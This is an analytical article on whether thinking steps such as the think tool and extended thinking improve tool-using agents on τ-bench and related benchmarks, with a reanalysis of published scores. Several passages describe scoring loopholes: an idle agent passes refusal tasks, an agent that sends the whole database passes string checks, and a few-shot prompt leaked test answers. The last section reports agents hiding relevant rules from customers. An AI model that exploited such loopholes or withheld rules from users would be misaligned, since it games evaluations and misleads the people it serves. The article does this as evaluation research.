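# Does a separate thinking step help tool-using language-model agents, and when?

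## What is a separate thinking step, and how is it tested?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses tools to work on a task. A tool is a function the program can run, such as a database search or a change to a booking. The model writes a request for a tool, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next request or a message to the user. Companies use agents for customer service and programming, among other work.

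A separate thinking step is a point in this cycle where the model writes reasoning instead of acting. The reasoning changes nothing in the outside world and only adds text to the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to produce the next word. Developers have built this step in several ways since 2022. Experiments differ in how much benefit they find, depending largely on which form of the step they used and how they measured success.

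### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the customer-service test that supplies much of the evidence on this subject, contains a short example of the loop. An airline gives its agent a policy, the written rules it must obey. Under this policy, the agent may not change a basic-economy booking and may cancel one only within 24 hours of purchase. At 3 p.m., a customer asks to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation, and the result shows a basic-economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. The agent replies that it cannot change the flight but can cancel the booking and make a new one. The customer settles for the cancellation, the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the database marks the reservation as cancelled.

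The hard part comes between the lookup and the reply. The lookup result doesn't show that changes are forbidden. The agent has to match the ticket class to one rule and the booking time to another, work out that 21 hours have passed, and see that two permitted actions would give the customer the same result as the forbidden one. A thinking step lets the model write this reasoning down before acting, which it can't do if it goes straight from the lookup result to the next action.

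### The forms a thinking step takes

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the thinking step to agent research, with a definition that fits every later form of it. *ReAct* describes an agent as a system that, at each step t, picks an action from a set A, given the context c_t of everything it has seen and done. It then enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language, and calls an action from L a "thought". The environment does not respond to a thought, which only adds to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought).

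Yao and colleagues used prompting to make PaLM-540B, a large Google model, write thoughts between its actions, without changing its weights. Their method, ReAct, put a handful of example runs in the prompt, with thoughts written by people between the actions, and the model continued the pattern. For question answering, the examples had a thought before every action. For a text game and a simulated web shop, where runs are long, thoughts appeared only occasionally, and the model determined when. The control, Act, used the same examples with the thoughts deleted. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly and Act 25.7%. On Fever, a fact-checking set, the scores were 60.9% and 58.9%. These gains were small, and they depended on the model. With the two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods tested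 on HotpotQA, and ReAct became the best only after the team trained those models on 3,000 successful runs.

The think tool applies the same idea through a tool call. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, recommended it to developers in March 2025, with a sample definition taken from τ-bench, whose standard environment includes the tool. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduced the full definition, which is very short. The tool takes one required text field, named "thought". According to the description given to the model, a call only appends the thought to the log, without fetching new information or changing the database. The tool has no underlying code. Willison explained that it gets the model to stop and write by relying on what the model has already learned about when to call tools.

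Built-in reasoning is text that a model learns in training to write before it answers or acts. Anthropic released its version, extended thinking, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shortly before the think tool. In its post on the tool, Anthropic explained that extended thinking happened before the model began its response, while the think tool was used during the response, once there were tool results to consider. In the airline example, that kind of extended thinking would run after the customer's message but before the lookup, when the ticket class was still unknown. The model would then do no separate reasoning before the reply that needed the most care.

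Interleaved thinking closes that gap by allowing built-in reasoning between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares the two arrangements on one task, in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model reasons once, then calls a calculator, queries a database and answers without reasoning again. With interleaving, it reasons again after the calculator returns $7,500 and once more after the database returns $5,200, when it works out the 44% difference before replying. The model can chain tool calls either way, and only the position of the reasoning changes. Interleaved thinking therefore happens at the same point as the think tool. This may partly explain why Anthropic later added a note to the top of its post recommending extended thinking over a dedicated think tool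 in most cases, though the note's stated reason is better integration and performance.

The forms also differ in how long the reasoning lasts and who can read it. A ReAct thought or a think-tool call is ordinary text that the developer sees in full. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers using built-in reasoning on Claude models receive either a summary written by a second model or an empty field, and no setting returns the raw text. This makes it very hard to check whether the reasoning drives the action or accurately reports what drove it.

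Anthropic keeps built-in reasoning from earlier turns in context by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models. On earlier Opus and Sonnet models, that reasoning is dropped when the user sends a new message. Think-tool calls stay in context on all of these models because the system treats them like any other tool call. An experiment that compares the think tool with built-in reasoning over several turns on an older model therefore also compares keeping earlier notes with discarding them.

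The table sets the four forms side by side. For built-in reasoning it gives the behaviour of Claude models.

| Form | When the model writes it | Who can read it | Does it stay for later turns? | Did training teach the model to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct thought line | Before each action, or at moments the model picks | The developer, in full | Yes | No, in the original version; examples in the prompt show the pattern |
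| Think tool | Between other tool calls, whenever the model calls it | The developer, in full | Yes, like any tool call | Only through general training in tool use |
| Built-in reasoning before the first action | After the user's message, before the first tool call | The developer, as a summary or not at all | On newer models yes, on older ones no | Yes |
| Interleaved thinking | Also after tool results | The developer, as a summary or not at all | On newer models yes, on older ones no | Yes |

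### τ-bench

τ-bench (the Greek letter is tau, for "tool-agent-user") comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has two domains. The retail domain has 115 tasks, set in a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The airline domain has 50 tasks, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In each, the agent gets the policy and a set of tools, some of which only read the database while others write to it. A second language model plays the customer. It works from a hidden instruction that fixes who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues refined these instructions through repeated trial runs until each task had only one correct outcome.

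Scoring can be automatic because each task has only one correct final database. When the conversation ends, the scoring program compares the agent's database with the correct one, and for some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain certain strings. In one retail task, the agent must process the return of a water bottle and quote the figures 54.04 and 41.64 to the customer. The score is 1 if every check that applies succeeds and 0 otherwise. No person or model has to judge the conversation, so scoring is cheap and repeatable. However, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the checks miss some rule-breaking. For example, an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent has broken the policy but can still score 1.

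The airline domain is a better test than the retail domain of whether thinking helps an agent follow rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. An agent can mostly rely on common sense in retail, but the airline's rules on baggage, refunds and payment are too arbitrary to guess.

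The team also read 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o had failed. In a little over half, the agent had filled in a tool's arguments wrongly, or had given the customer wrong information or left some out. In a quarter, it had made the wrong decision about what to do under the rules, and in the remaining 19% it had dealt with only part of the request. A brief written check might catch errors of all these kinds, though that is a guess until someone tests it.

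To find out which steps decide the outcome, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, separated steps that change the environment from steps that only read it. Each additional mistake in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline domain and up to 96% in retail. Some of this effect follows from the scoring, which depends on little besides the database. Still, the result suggests that a thinking step could help most just before the agent makes a change.

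The airline domain has serious faults, however. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% there, against 6% in retail. In many airline tasks the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. GPT-4o's published airline score is lower, at 35.2%. The same flaw could make a thinking step look more helpful than it is, since any change that makes an agent less likely to alter bookings will pass some of these tasks, even if the agent hasn't understood the rule.

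Princeton researchers who run a public leaderboard for agents also report known faults in the grading or task description of 24 of the 50 airline tasks, on their page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*. The companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes the remaining 26 tasks and the kinds of fault that led to the exclusions. For example, some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that reasons correctly and refuses to cancel loses the point on such a task.

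Sierra has since published several successors. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well. In its new telecom domain, the agent can switch on roaming for a phone line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. A program assembled 2,285 tasks from small building blocks, and the standard test uses 114 of them. The test judges success by whether the final state meets set conditions, such as a working connection. Models scored about 20 points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled every tool themselves. That gap comes from communication and coordination, and more reasoning about the rules may do little to close it.

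Barres and colleagues also checked the simulated customers for errors. They found an error rate of 16% in telecom, with 6% critical errors, and 40% in the original retail domain, with 12% critical. τ-bench had given a lower estimate, attributing at most 4% of the failures examined to the simulated customer, but that estimate covered only failed conversations in the airline domain.

Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes the next version, released in March 2026. This version adds a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules, and some of its tools, in a collection of 698 documents. It also adds live speech, with 278 spoken tasks according to *τ-Voice*. The airline, retail and telecom tasks were corrected after outside audits, so scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues,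 2026), has an AI developer build the customer-service agent and then tests that agent on simulated users.

### Counting success with pass^k

An airline that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same case right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure they call pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

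pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure.

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task, pass^1 is 4/5, or 0.8. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and six of them leave out the failure, so pass^2 is 0.6. All five attempts together include the failure, so pass^5 is 0.

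Research on code generation more often uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, estimated as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and again averaged over tasks. This suits cases where a programmer can run tests and keep the attempt that works. For the same record of 4 successes in 5 attempts, pass@1 is also 0.8, but pass@2 is 1 because, with only one failure, every pair of attempts includes a success. Increasing k never lowers pass@k or raises pass^k.

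Because pass^k is averaged over tasks, it depends on how failures are distributed across them. If two agents each try two tasks five times and succeed in 8 of the 10 attempts, both have a pass^1 of 0.8. An agent that fails once on each task has a pass^5 of 0, while one that fails twice on the same task has a pass^5 of 0.5. In the retail domain, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

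In the airline domain, each of the 50 tasks is attempted five times, so one failure on an otherwise perfect task lowers that task's pass^5 from 1 to 0 and the overall figure by two percentage points. A high pass^k is also evidence of consistency, not necessarily of ability. The agent that does nothing scores 38% in this domain at every k because it does the same thing each time.

### Three different comparisons

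Experiments on thinking steps address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether thinking works better than no thinking, whether one form of thinking works better than another, and whether more thinking works better than less.

A test of whether thinking helps has to keep everything else fixed. Comparing ReAct with Act comes close, since the two prompts differ only in the thoughts. In the original τ-bench experiments, ReAct also beat Act, but both lost to agents that used the models' native format for tool calls and wrote no thoughts. That loss doesn't show that thinking hurts, because the format of the actions changed as well. On the newest models, comparing thinking with no thinking is often impossible. Anthropic lists several, including Claude Opus 5.5, on which developers cannot turn thinking off, so clean tests have to use older or smaller models.

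Comparisons between forms of thinking step are harder to interpret, because the forms differ in timing, in how long the text is kept and often in their instructions. Anthropic's airline test of the think tool had four configurations: no thinking, extended thinking alone, the think tool alone, and the think tool with a prompt containing worked examples of how to reason about airline requests. Comparing the last configuration with the first mixes the effect of having a place to think with the effect of the worked examples. If the last is compared with extended thinking instead, the two differ in both the form of thinking and the worked examples.

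Tests can also compare different amounts of thinking. On older Claude models, developers set a thinking budget in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target, and the model may leave most of it unused. On newer models, developers set an effort level instead, and the model can skip thinking on easy requests.

In the airline results of Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), two models scored no better at a higher reasoning setting. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% (11 tasks) at low effort and 18% (9 tasks) at high. Claude Opus 4 scored 44% both at its default setting and in the entry marked "High", and the two runs cost $150.15 and $150.29. Since developers pay for reasoning by the token, the 14-cent difference suggests that the higher setting produced hardly any extra reasoning, unless the conversations also got shorter. The program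 running the model made a far larger difference. On the leaderboard's page *TAU-bench Airline*, o4-mini at high effort scored 56% in τ-bench's own tool-calling program, compared with 18% in a general-purpose one.

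## What did the first tests of the think tool find?

In the original τ-bench experiments of 2024, Yao and colleagues added a function called "think" to agents that used their models' native format for tool calls, but scores did not rise. The team published no figures for this trial and did not name the models, so readers cannot tell how small a gain it could have detected. They suggested that the function might not have helped because training had not taught most of these models to reason through a tool call.

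Written thoughts did help when agents wrote their actions as plain text. In that setting, ReAct, which includes thoughts, beat Act, which leaves them out. Yao and colleagues suggested that the models were unfamiliar with the text format for actions, and that a thought helped them get from what they had just read to an action in that format. A model that already handles tool calls fluently would need this help less. The null result could therefore mean either that the models could not use the tool well or that they had little need for it.

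If the first explanation is right, a better-trained or better-instructed model should benefit from the tool. In tests published in March 2025, Anthropic used a newer model and, in one configuration, also showed it how to use the tool.

### Anthropic's scores on τ-bench

The tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presents as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Developers can switch a hybrid model's extended thinking on or off, so Anthropic could compare extended thinking with the think tool without changing models. The table gives Anthropic's full results as proportions. The baseline had neither the tool nor extended thinking.

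| Domain and configuration | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, think tool with prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| Airline, think tool alone | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Airline, extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
| Airline, baseline | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Retail, think tool alone | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
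| Retail, extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| Retail, baseline | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |

The think tool with the prompt raised the airline score by 25 percentage points. The tool alone raised it by 7, about as much as extended thinking did. In retail, the tool alone added 3 points, and extended thinking scored slightly below the baseline.

The text of Anthropic's post and its table agree on the retail figures but not on the airline ones. The text puts the airline baseline at 0.370 and the tool with the prompt at 0.570, a relative gain of 54%, while the table's figures give 76%. Anthropic does not explain the mismatch, but the table is more likely to be right. Each of its airline scores equals a whole number of successes in 250 runs, or five attempts at each of the 50 tasks. For example, 0.332 is 83 successes and 0.584 is 146. The text's figures can't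 come from 250 runs, since 0.570 would require 142.5 successes.

The table also matches the scores from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month earlier. The news site Data Phoenix reported these as 58.4% for airline and 81.2% for retail, and explained that the model had a "planning" tool that encouraged it to write down its thoughts. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, listed the same scores as results without extended thinking and compared the retail score with 73.5% for OpenAI's o1. That description is correct, but readers could easily infer that the model had no separate place to reason. According to Anthropic's later table, Claude without the tool would have scored 78.3% in retail, still ahead of o1, but only 33.2% in airline.

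### Which tasks became more reliable

Because the agent attempted each task five times, the five pass^k scores show how many tasks it solved never, once, twice and so on. With the tool and the prompt, pass^5 was 0.340, so the agent solved 17 of the 50 tasks every time. In pass^4, a task with five successes counts as 1 and a task with four counts as one fifth, because only one of the five possible groups of four attempts leaves out the failure. The pass^4 score of 0.356, multiplied by 50, is 17.8. The 17 perfect tasks contribute 17, so the other 0.8 must come from four tasks with four successes each. Repeating these steps down to pass^1 gives whole numbers of tasks for every airline configuration.

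| Airline tasks solved in | 0 of 5 attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Extended thinking | 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Think tool alone | 13 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Think tool with prompt | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 17 |

The tool alone cut the number of tasks that Claude never solved from 20 to 13. The number that Claude solved every time stayed at five, though more tasks reached four successes. Adding the prompt raised the number that Claude solved every time to 17.

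Anthropic wrote that the improvements from the tool held up to k = 5 and took this as a sign that the tool helped Claude with edge cases. The improvement did hold for the tool with the prompt, which led the baseline by 23 to 26 points at every k. The lead of the tool alone grew slightly in retail, from 3 points to 4, but in the airline domain it shrank from 7 points at k = 1 to zero at k = 5. An airline that needs the same case handled correctly every time would have gained little from adding the tool without instructions.

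### The effect of the prompt

In its airline prompt, Anthropic told Claude to use the think tool as a scratchpad before taking any action, and before replying to the customer after receiving tool results. Each time, Claude was to list the applicable rules, check that it had all the information it needed, verify that the planned action complied with the policy, and check the tool results for errors.

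Two worked examples followed. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the sample thought checks whether the booking is less than 24 hours old, then the ticket class and insurance, then whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip. In the other, a customer wants three tickets to New York with two checked bags each. The sample thought calculates that a regular member gets one free bag per ticket and must pay $150 for the other three, while silver and gold members pay nothing. It also restates payment rules, such as the limit of one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking.

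The prompt could therefore have raised the score in several ways. It made Claude think more often and gave it a checklist. It also repeated some of the airline's hardest rules and showed how to apply them, which might have helped even if Claude had written no thoughts. Anthropic did not test a configuration with the same rules and checklist in the prompt but no tool, so the 25-point gain is the combined effect of the tool and the prompt.

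Two narrower comparisons in Anthropic's data each change only one thing. Adding the tool to the baseline raised the score by 7 points, and adding the prompt to the tool raised it by another 18. Most of the gain therefore appeared when Anthropic added instructions to a tool that Claude already had. Anthropic similarly suggested that examples of how to think helped the most because the airline policy is complex.

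The comparison with extended thinking has the same weakness. Anthropic called the prompted tool significantly better, but extended thinking received no worked examples. Without the prompt, the tool scored 0.404, almost the same as extended thinking, so these results give no reason to prefer a tool call to built-in reasoning. Anthropic also does not report which tasks it used to optimise the prompt. If it revised the prompt after reading failures on the same 50 tasks, the final score would overstate how well the prompt works on new requests.

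### How much of the gain could be chance?

Anthropic published no error margins for its τ-bench scores. If each configuration had attempted each task only once, the standard error of the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, on n tasks would be

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

The standard error is roughly the size of gap that luck alone tends to produce. Anthropic's text gives airline scores of 0.370 and 0.570 on 50 tasks. The standard error is 9.8 points, so the 20-point gap is about two standard errors. If the two configurations were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least two standard errors about one time in twenty. The retail scores are 0.783 and 0.812 on 115 tasks, with a standard error of 5.3 points. That 2.9-point gap is about half a standard error, and luck would produce a gap of at least half a standard error between equally good configurations more than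 half the time.

Running each task five times averages out much of the error from variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the error from which 50 tasks the benchmark contains. Treating the 250 airline runs as 250 separate tasks would put the 25-point gap at 5.8 standard errors, which is too high. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, reports that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. The correct method scores each task by the share of its attempts that succeeded and calculates the standard error from the spread of those 50 scores, which puts the airline gap at 3.5 standard errors.

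Pairing can reduce the error further. All the configurations faced the same tasks, and some tasks are hard for every configuration. The calculation above counts these differences in difficulty as noise. A paired analysis subtracts one configuration's score from the other's on each task and uses only the spread of these differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended both repeated answers and question-level differences for making comparisons between models more precise. Work from 2025, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

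Anthropic did not publish results for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can do the paired calculation. The table gives each gap in standard errors, first without pairing and then in the best case for pairing. In that best case, a change to the agent raises the success rate by the same amount on every task, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs.

| Comparison | Gap in pass^1, in points | Standard errors, unpaired | Standard errors, paired, best case |
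|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: tool with prompt against baseline | 25.2 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Airline: tool with prompt against tool alone | 18.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Airline: extended thinking against baseline | 8.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Airline: tool alone against baseline | 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Retail: tool alone against baseline | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The gain from the tool and prompt together is therefore unlikely to be luck. The effect of the tool alone is much less certain. In the airline domain, it could be a real gain of several points or nothing at all, and the retail gain would be less than two standard errors even in the best case.

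This makes the 2024 null result less puzzling. Yao and colleagues ran at least three attempts per task for their main results. If they tested the think function in a similar way, they could easily have missed a gain of 3 to 7 points. The two sets of results are consistent with a bare think tool helping a little, and they do not show that newer training caused the difference between them. A footnote to Anthropic's post is also evidence that a model does not need training in extended thinking to benefit from the tool. It reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an older model without that feature, gained from the same configuration, though it gives no scores.

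### Flaws in the airline test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an audit by Zhu and colleagues, reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks. Claude's baseline was lower, at 33.2%. Over 250 runs, the idle agent would have succeeded in 95, while the baseline succeeded in 83. On pass^5, the idle agent's 38% is higher than even the 34% that Claude reached with the tool and the prompt.

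Part of Claude's gain may therefore have come from greater caution, since Anthropic prompted it to verify every planned action against the policy. Such a gain can be real, because the airline wants correct refusals. Separate scores for the 19 tasks that the idle agent passes and the other 31 would help distinguish understanding from hesitancy, but Anthropic reports only overall scores.

The audit also found a smaller loophole. In a few tasks, the scoring program only checks for certain text in the agent's messages, so an agent that sends the customer the entire database passes. Such an agent scores 40% in the airline domain and 9.6% in retail. A thinking step is unlikely to make an agent do this, so this loophole matters less here. The retail result is more trustworthy with respect to both loopholes, though the gain there was small.

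If the gap in points between the baseline and the prompted tool stayed the same, dropping the 24 faulty tasks listed on Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* would reduce it from 3.5 standard errors to about 2.5. But the gap could also grow or shrink, and the answer keys that penalise correct refusals may have hidden some of the benefit of careful reasoning.

The Princeton team also found a data leak. The official τ-bench code includes a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contains sample conversations for the model to imitate. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, some of these samples were tasks from the test itself, so the prompt included their answers. The team discovered this only after paying for a full set of runs, when it used a language model to search the agents' logs for odd behaviour. According to a notice dated 8 December 2025 on *TAU-bench Airline*, the team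 removed the affected results from its leaderboard.

None of Anthropic's four configurations matches the few-shot agent, so the leak is no reason to discount their scores. But the leak does show that worked examples can inflate a result when they overlap with the test. The two examples Anthropic published look generic, with placeholder details such as flight "ABC123", but Anthropic presented them as an example of the prompt and may have used others in its tests.

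The leaderboard also provides a rough outside check on Anthropic's baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its default setting scored 56% in one agent program and 44% in another, with one run in each. At the high reasoning setting, it scored 52% and 44%. A single run on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the differences between settings could be due to chance. But both default scores are well above Anthropic's baseline of 33.2%, and the higher one is close to the 58.4% Anthropic got with its prompt. The think tool that comes with τ-bench may explain part of the gap between the default scores and Anthropic's baseline. The rest probably comes from differences between the agent programs, and a different baseline could have made Anthropic's gain considerably smaller.

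### The SWE-bench test

Anthropic also tested the tool on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent edits code to resolve real bug reports from software projects and automatic tests check the result. It compared 30 samples with the tool and 144 without, and found an average improvement of 1.6%. The difference was statistically significant (Welch's t-test, t = 6.71, p < 0.001) and was 1.47 times the typical spread between samples (d = 1.47).

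Anthropic does not define "sample," but it must mean an entire run through the benchmark. If the improvement is 1.6 percentage points, an effect size of 1.47 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. An agent either solves or fails each task, so at Claude's success rate of about 62%, results on individual tasks would have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points. Only averages over hundreds of tasks vary as little as 1.1 points.

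This makes the SWE-bench result the most precise of those from Anthropic's tests. The standard error is only about a quarter of a point, so luck in individual runs can't explain the gain. But the gain is small. Anthropic's reported score of 0.623 is for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, so 1.6 points is about eight more bugs fixed per run. Because every run used the same tasks, the tiny p-value is much better evidence of a gain on this benchmark than of a gain on other programming work.

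Here too the tool came with advice, although Anthropic described the test as isolating the tool's effect. In the tool's description, Anthropic told Claude to think of several fixes after finding the source of a bug and judge which would be simplest and most effective. If a test failed, Claude was to think of ways to fix the failure. Putting the same advice in the ordinary prompt, without the tool, would have shown whether the tool itself mattered. Anthropic also doesn't explain why one group was nearly five times as large as the other. If the company ran the two groups at different times, any change to the agent in between could account for part of such a small difference.

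### Anthropic's advice and how it changed

From these results, Anthropic listed three situations in which the think tool helps. The agent may need to study the output of earlier tool calls before acting, and may have to change its approach. It may need to check that it complies with detailed policies. Or it may face a long series of decisions in which each step builds on earlier ones and mistakes have serious consequences.

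Anthropic also reported cases where it found no improvement. If a task takes a single tool call, or several that can run in parallel, the model gets no new information between calls that would change its plan. If the instructions are simple and the model already follows them well, there are few mistakes for extra thinking to correct. In either case, the tool still lengthens the prompt and may lengthen the output, and developers pay for both.

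This advice fits how the tool is supposed to work, but the published tests support only part of it. The larger gain in the airline domain, where the rules are harder, agrees with the advice on policies. However, there is no retail figure with a prompt to compare with the airline one, and the gains from the tool alone, 7 points in airline and 3 in retail, are too uncertain to show which domain benefited more. Anthropic published no scores for the cases where it found no improvement, and no test that varied the number of steps while keeping the rules the same.

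Anthropic's practical advice on prompting has better support. It recommended giving the model examples from the developer's field that show how detailed the reasoning should be and how to break complex instructions into steps. It also found that long instructions about the tool worked better in the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) than in the tool's description. It gave no figures for that comparison, but the 18-point difference between the tool with and without prompting in the airline domain shows how much instructions can matter.

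In its original post, Anthropic recommended extended thinking for simpler tool use and for coding, mathematics and physics problems that need no tools. It recommended the think tool for long chains of tool calls and policy-heavy work. A note Anthropic added later reversed this advice for most cases. Chinese and Japanese translations of the post date the original to 20 March 2025 and the note to 15 December 2025. A copy saved on 25 July 2025 lacks the note, which is consistent with the December date.

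In May 2025, Anthropic introduced extended thinking with tool use in its Claude 4 models. Their built-in reasoning could then take tool results into account, which had been the think tool's main advantage. Anthropic also dropped the planning tool from its coding tests of Claude 4.

Anthropic wrote in the note that extended thinking had improved, but it published no new scores. The post's only figures comparing extended thinking with the think tool are still those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In those tests, extended thinking and the unprompted tool scored nearly the same in the airline domain, and the tool scored 4 points higher in retail.

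## Does the think tool help other models and tasks?

When Willison described the think tool in March 2025, he expected it to help other providers' models too. In later tests, customer service agents mostly did worse when they had to use the tool, while a puzzle-solving agent did better with it.

### Forced thinking in customer service

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b) and DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without the think tool. They used the retail and airline domains of τ-bench and a set of phone tasks from ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that talk to a user. ToolSandbox scores each run from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches a list of milestones, and the team counted scores above 0.9 as successes.

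In one arm, the agent had only the benchmark's ordinary tools. In the other, it also had the think tool and had to call it before every step. Each agent attempted each task three times. The table gives pass^1 in percent.

| Model | Retail, no tool | Retail, forced | Airline, no tool | Airline, forced | Phone, no tool | Phone, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 | 59.7 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
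| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 | 66.7 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Forced thinking raised the score in 5 of the 15 comparisons and lowered it in 10. That count alone is weak evidence, since 15 coin tosses give ten or more tails about 15% of the time. The individual airline results are uncertain too. GPT-5's fall of 8.7 points, the largest change in the table, is about one standard error without pairing and at most 2.5 with it. GPT-4.1's rise of 8 points on the same tasks is 1.0 standard error without pairing and at most 2.0 with it.

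The retail results are more convincing. Four of the five models did worse, and the average score across all five fell by 4.4 points, which is at most 3.7 standard errors. In the airline domain, the average fell by 2.8 points, which is at most 1.5 standard errors and could easily be luck. The phone scores rose by an average of 0.8 points.

Forced thinking also made most of the retail agents less consistent. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass^2 fell from 59.7% to 46.1%, nearly twice as much as its pass^1 did. GPT-4.1's pass^2 fell from 63.5% to 52.5%.

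These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the two teams tested different uses of the tool. Claude could choose when to call it, so it could skip the thought before asking for a customer's name and use the tool before issuing a refund. Li and colleagues tested only compulsory thinking, with very general instructions and no worked airline examples like those in Anthropic's prompt. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b also have built-in reasoning, so they may have reasoned even without the tool.

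### Changing the instructions

Li and colleagues also varied how much the agents thought by adding an instruction to the system prompt. In the low setting, they told agents to answer quickly and intuitively, without step-by-step reasoning. In the high setting, they told agents to analyze the problem at length, breaking it down and checking the logic. More thinking did not reliably raise pass^2 or lengthen the agents' messages to the customer, and in several settings those messages became shorter.

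In another test, the team changed only the tool's description. In the default version, the agent was told to use the tool for complex reasoning or as a memory aid. In one alternative, it was told to reason about the database, the tools and its next action, and in the other, about what the user needed to know to make an informed decision. The table gives pass^1 in percent for the retail and airline tasks combined. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer in the first two score columns, and GPT-5 in the last.

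| Set-up | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o, with GPT-5 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 57.8 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Forced, default description | 52.3 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
| Forced, reason about the next action | 52.7 | 61.6 | 52.3 |
| Forced, reason about the user's needs | 55.6 | 60.2 | 53.1 |

Both alternatives did better than the default description, but every agent still scored lower with them than without the tool. GPT-4o lost about as much when the stronger model played the customer (last column), so a weak simulated customer is less likely to have caused the loss.

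This is the closest the study came to separating the effect of the tool from the effect of its instructions. The instructions were only a sentence long and contained no airline or retail rules, so the results don't show whether a detailed prompt like Anthropic's would have turned the loss into a gain.

### What the customer doesn't know

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to a failure of communication. The agent can read the policy and the database, but the customer sees only the agent's messages, and many database changes depend on the customer's decision. In their account, the agent considers a relevant rule in its private thought but leaves it out of its message. The customer then approves an action without knowing about the rule, and the agent carries out the action.

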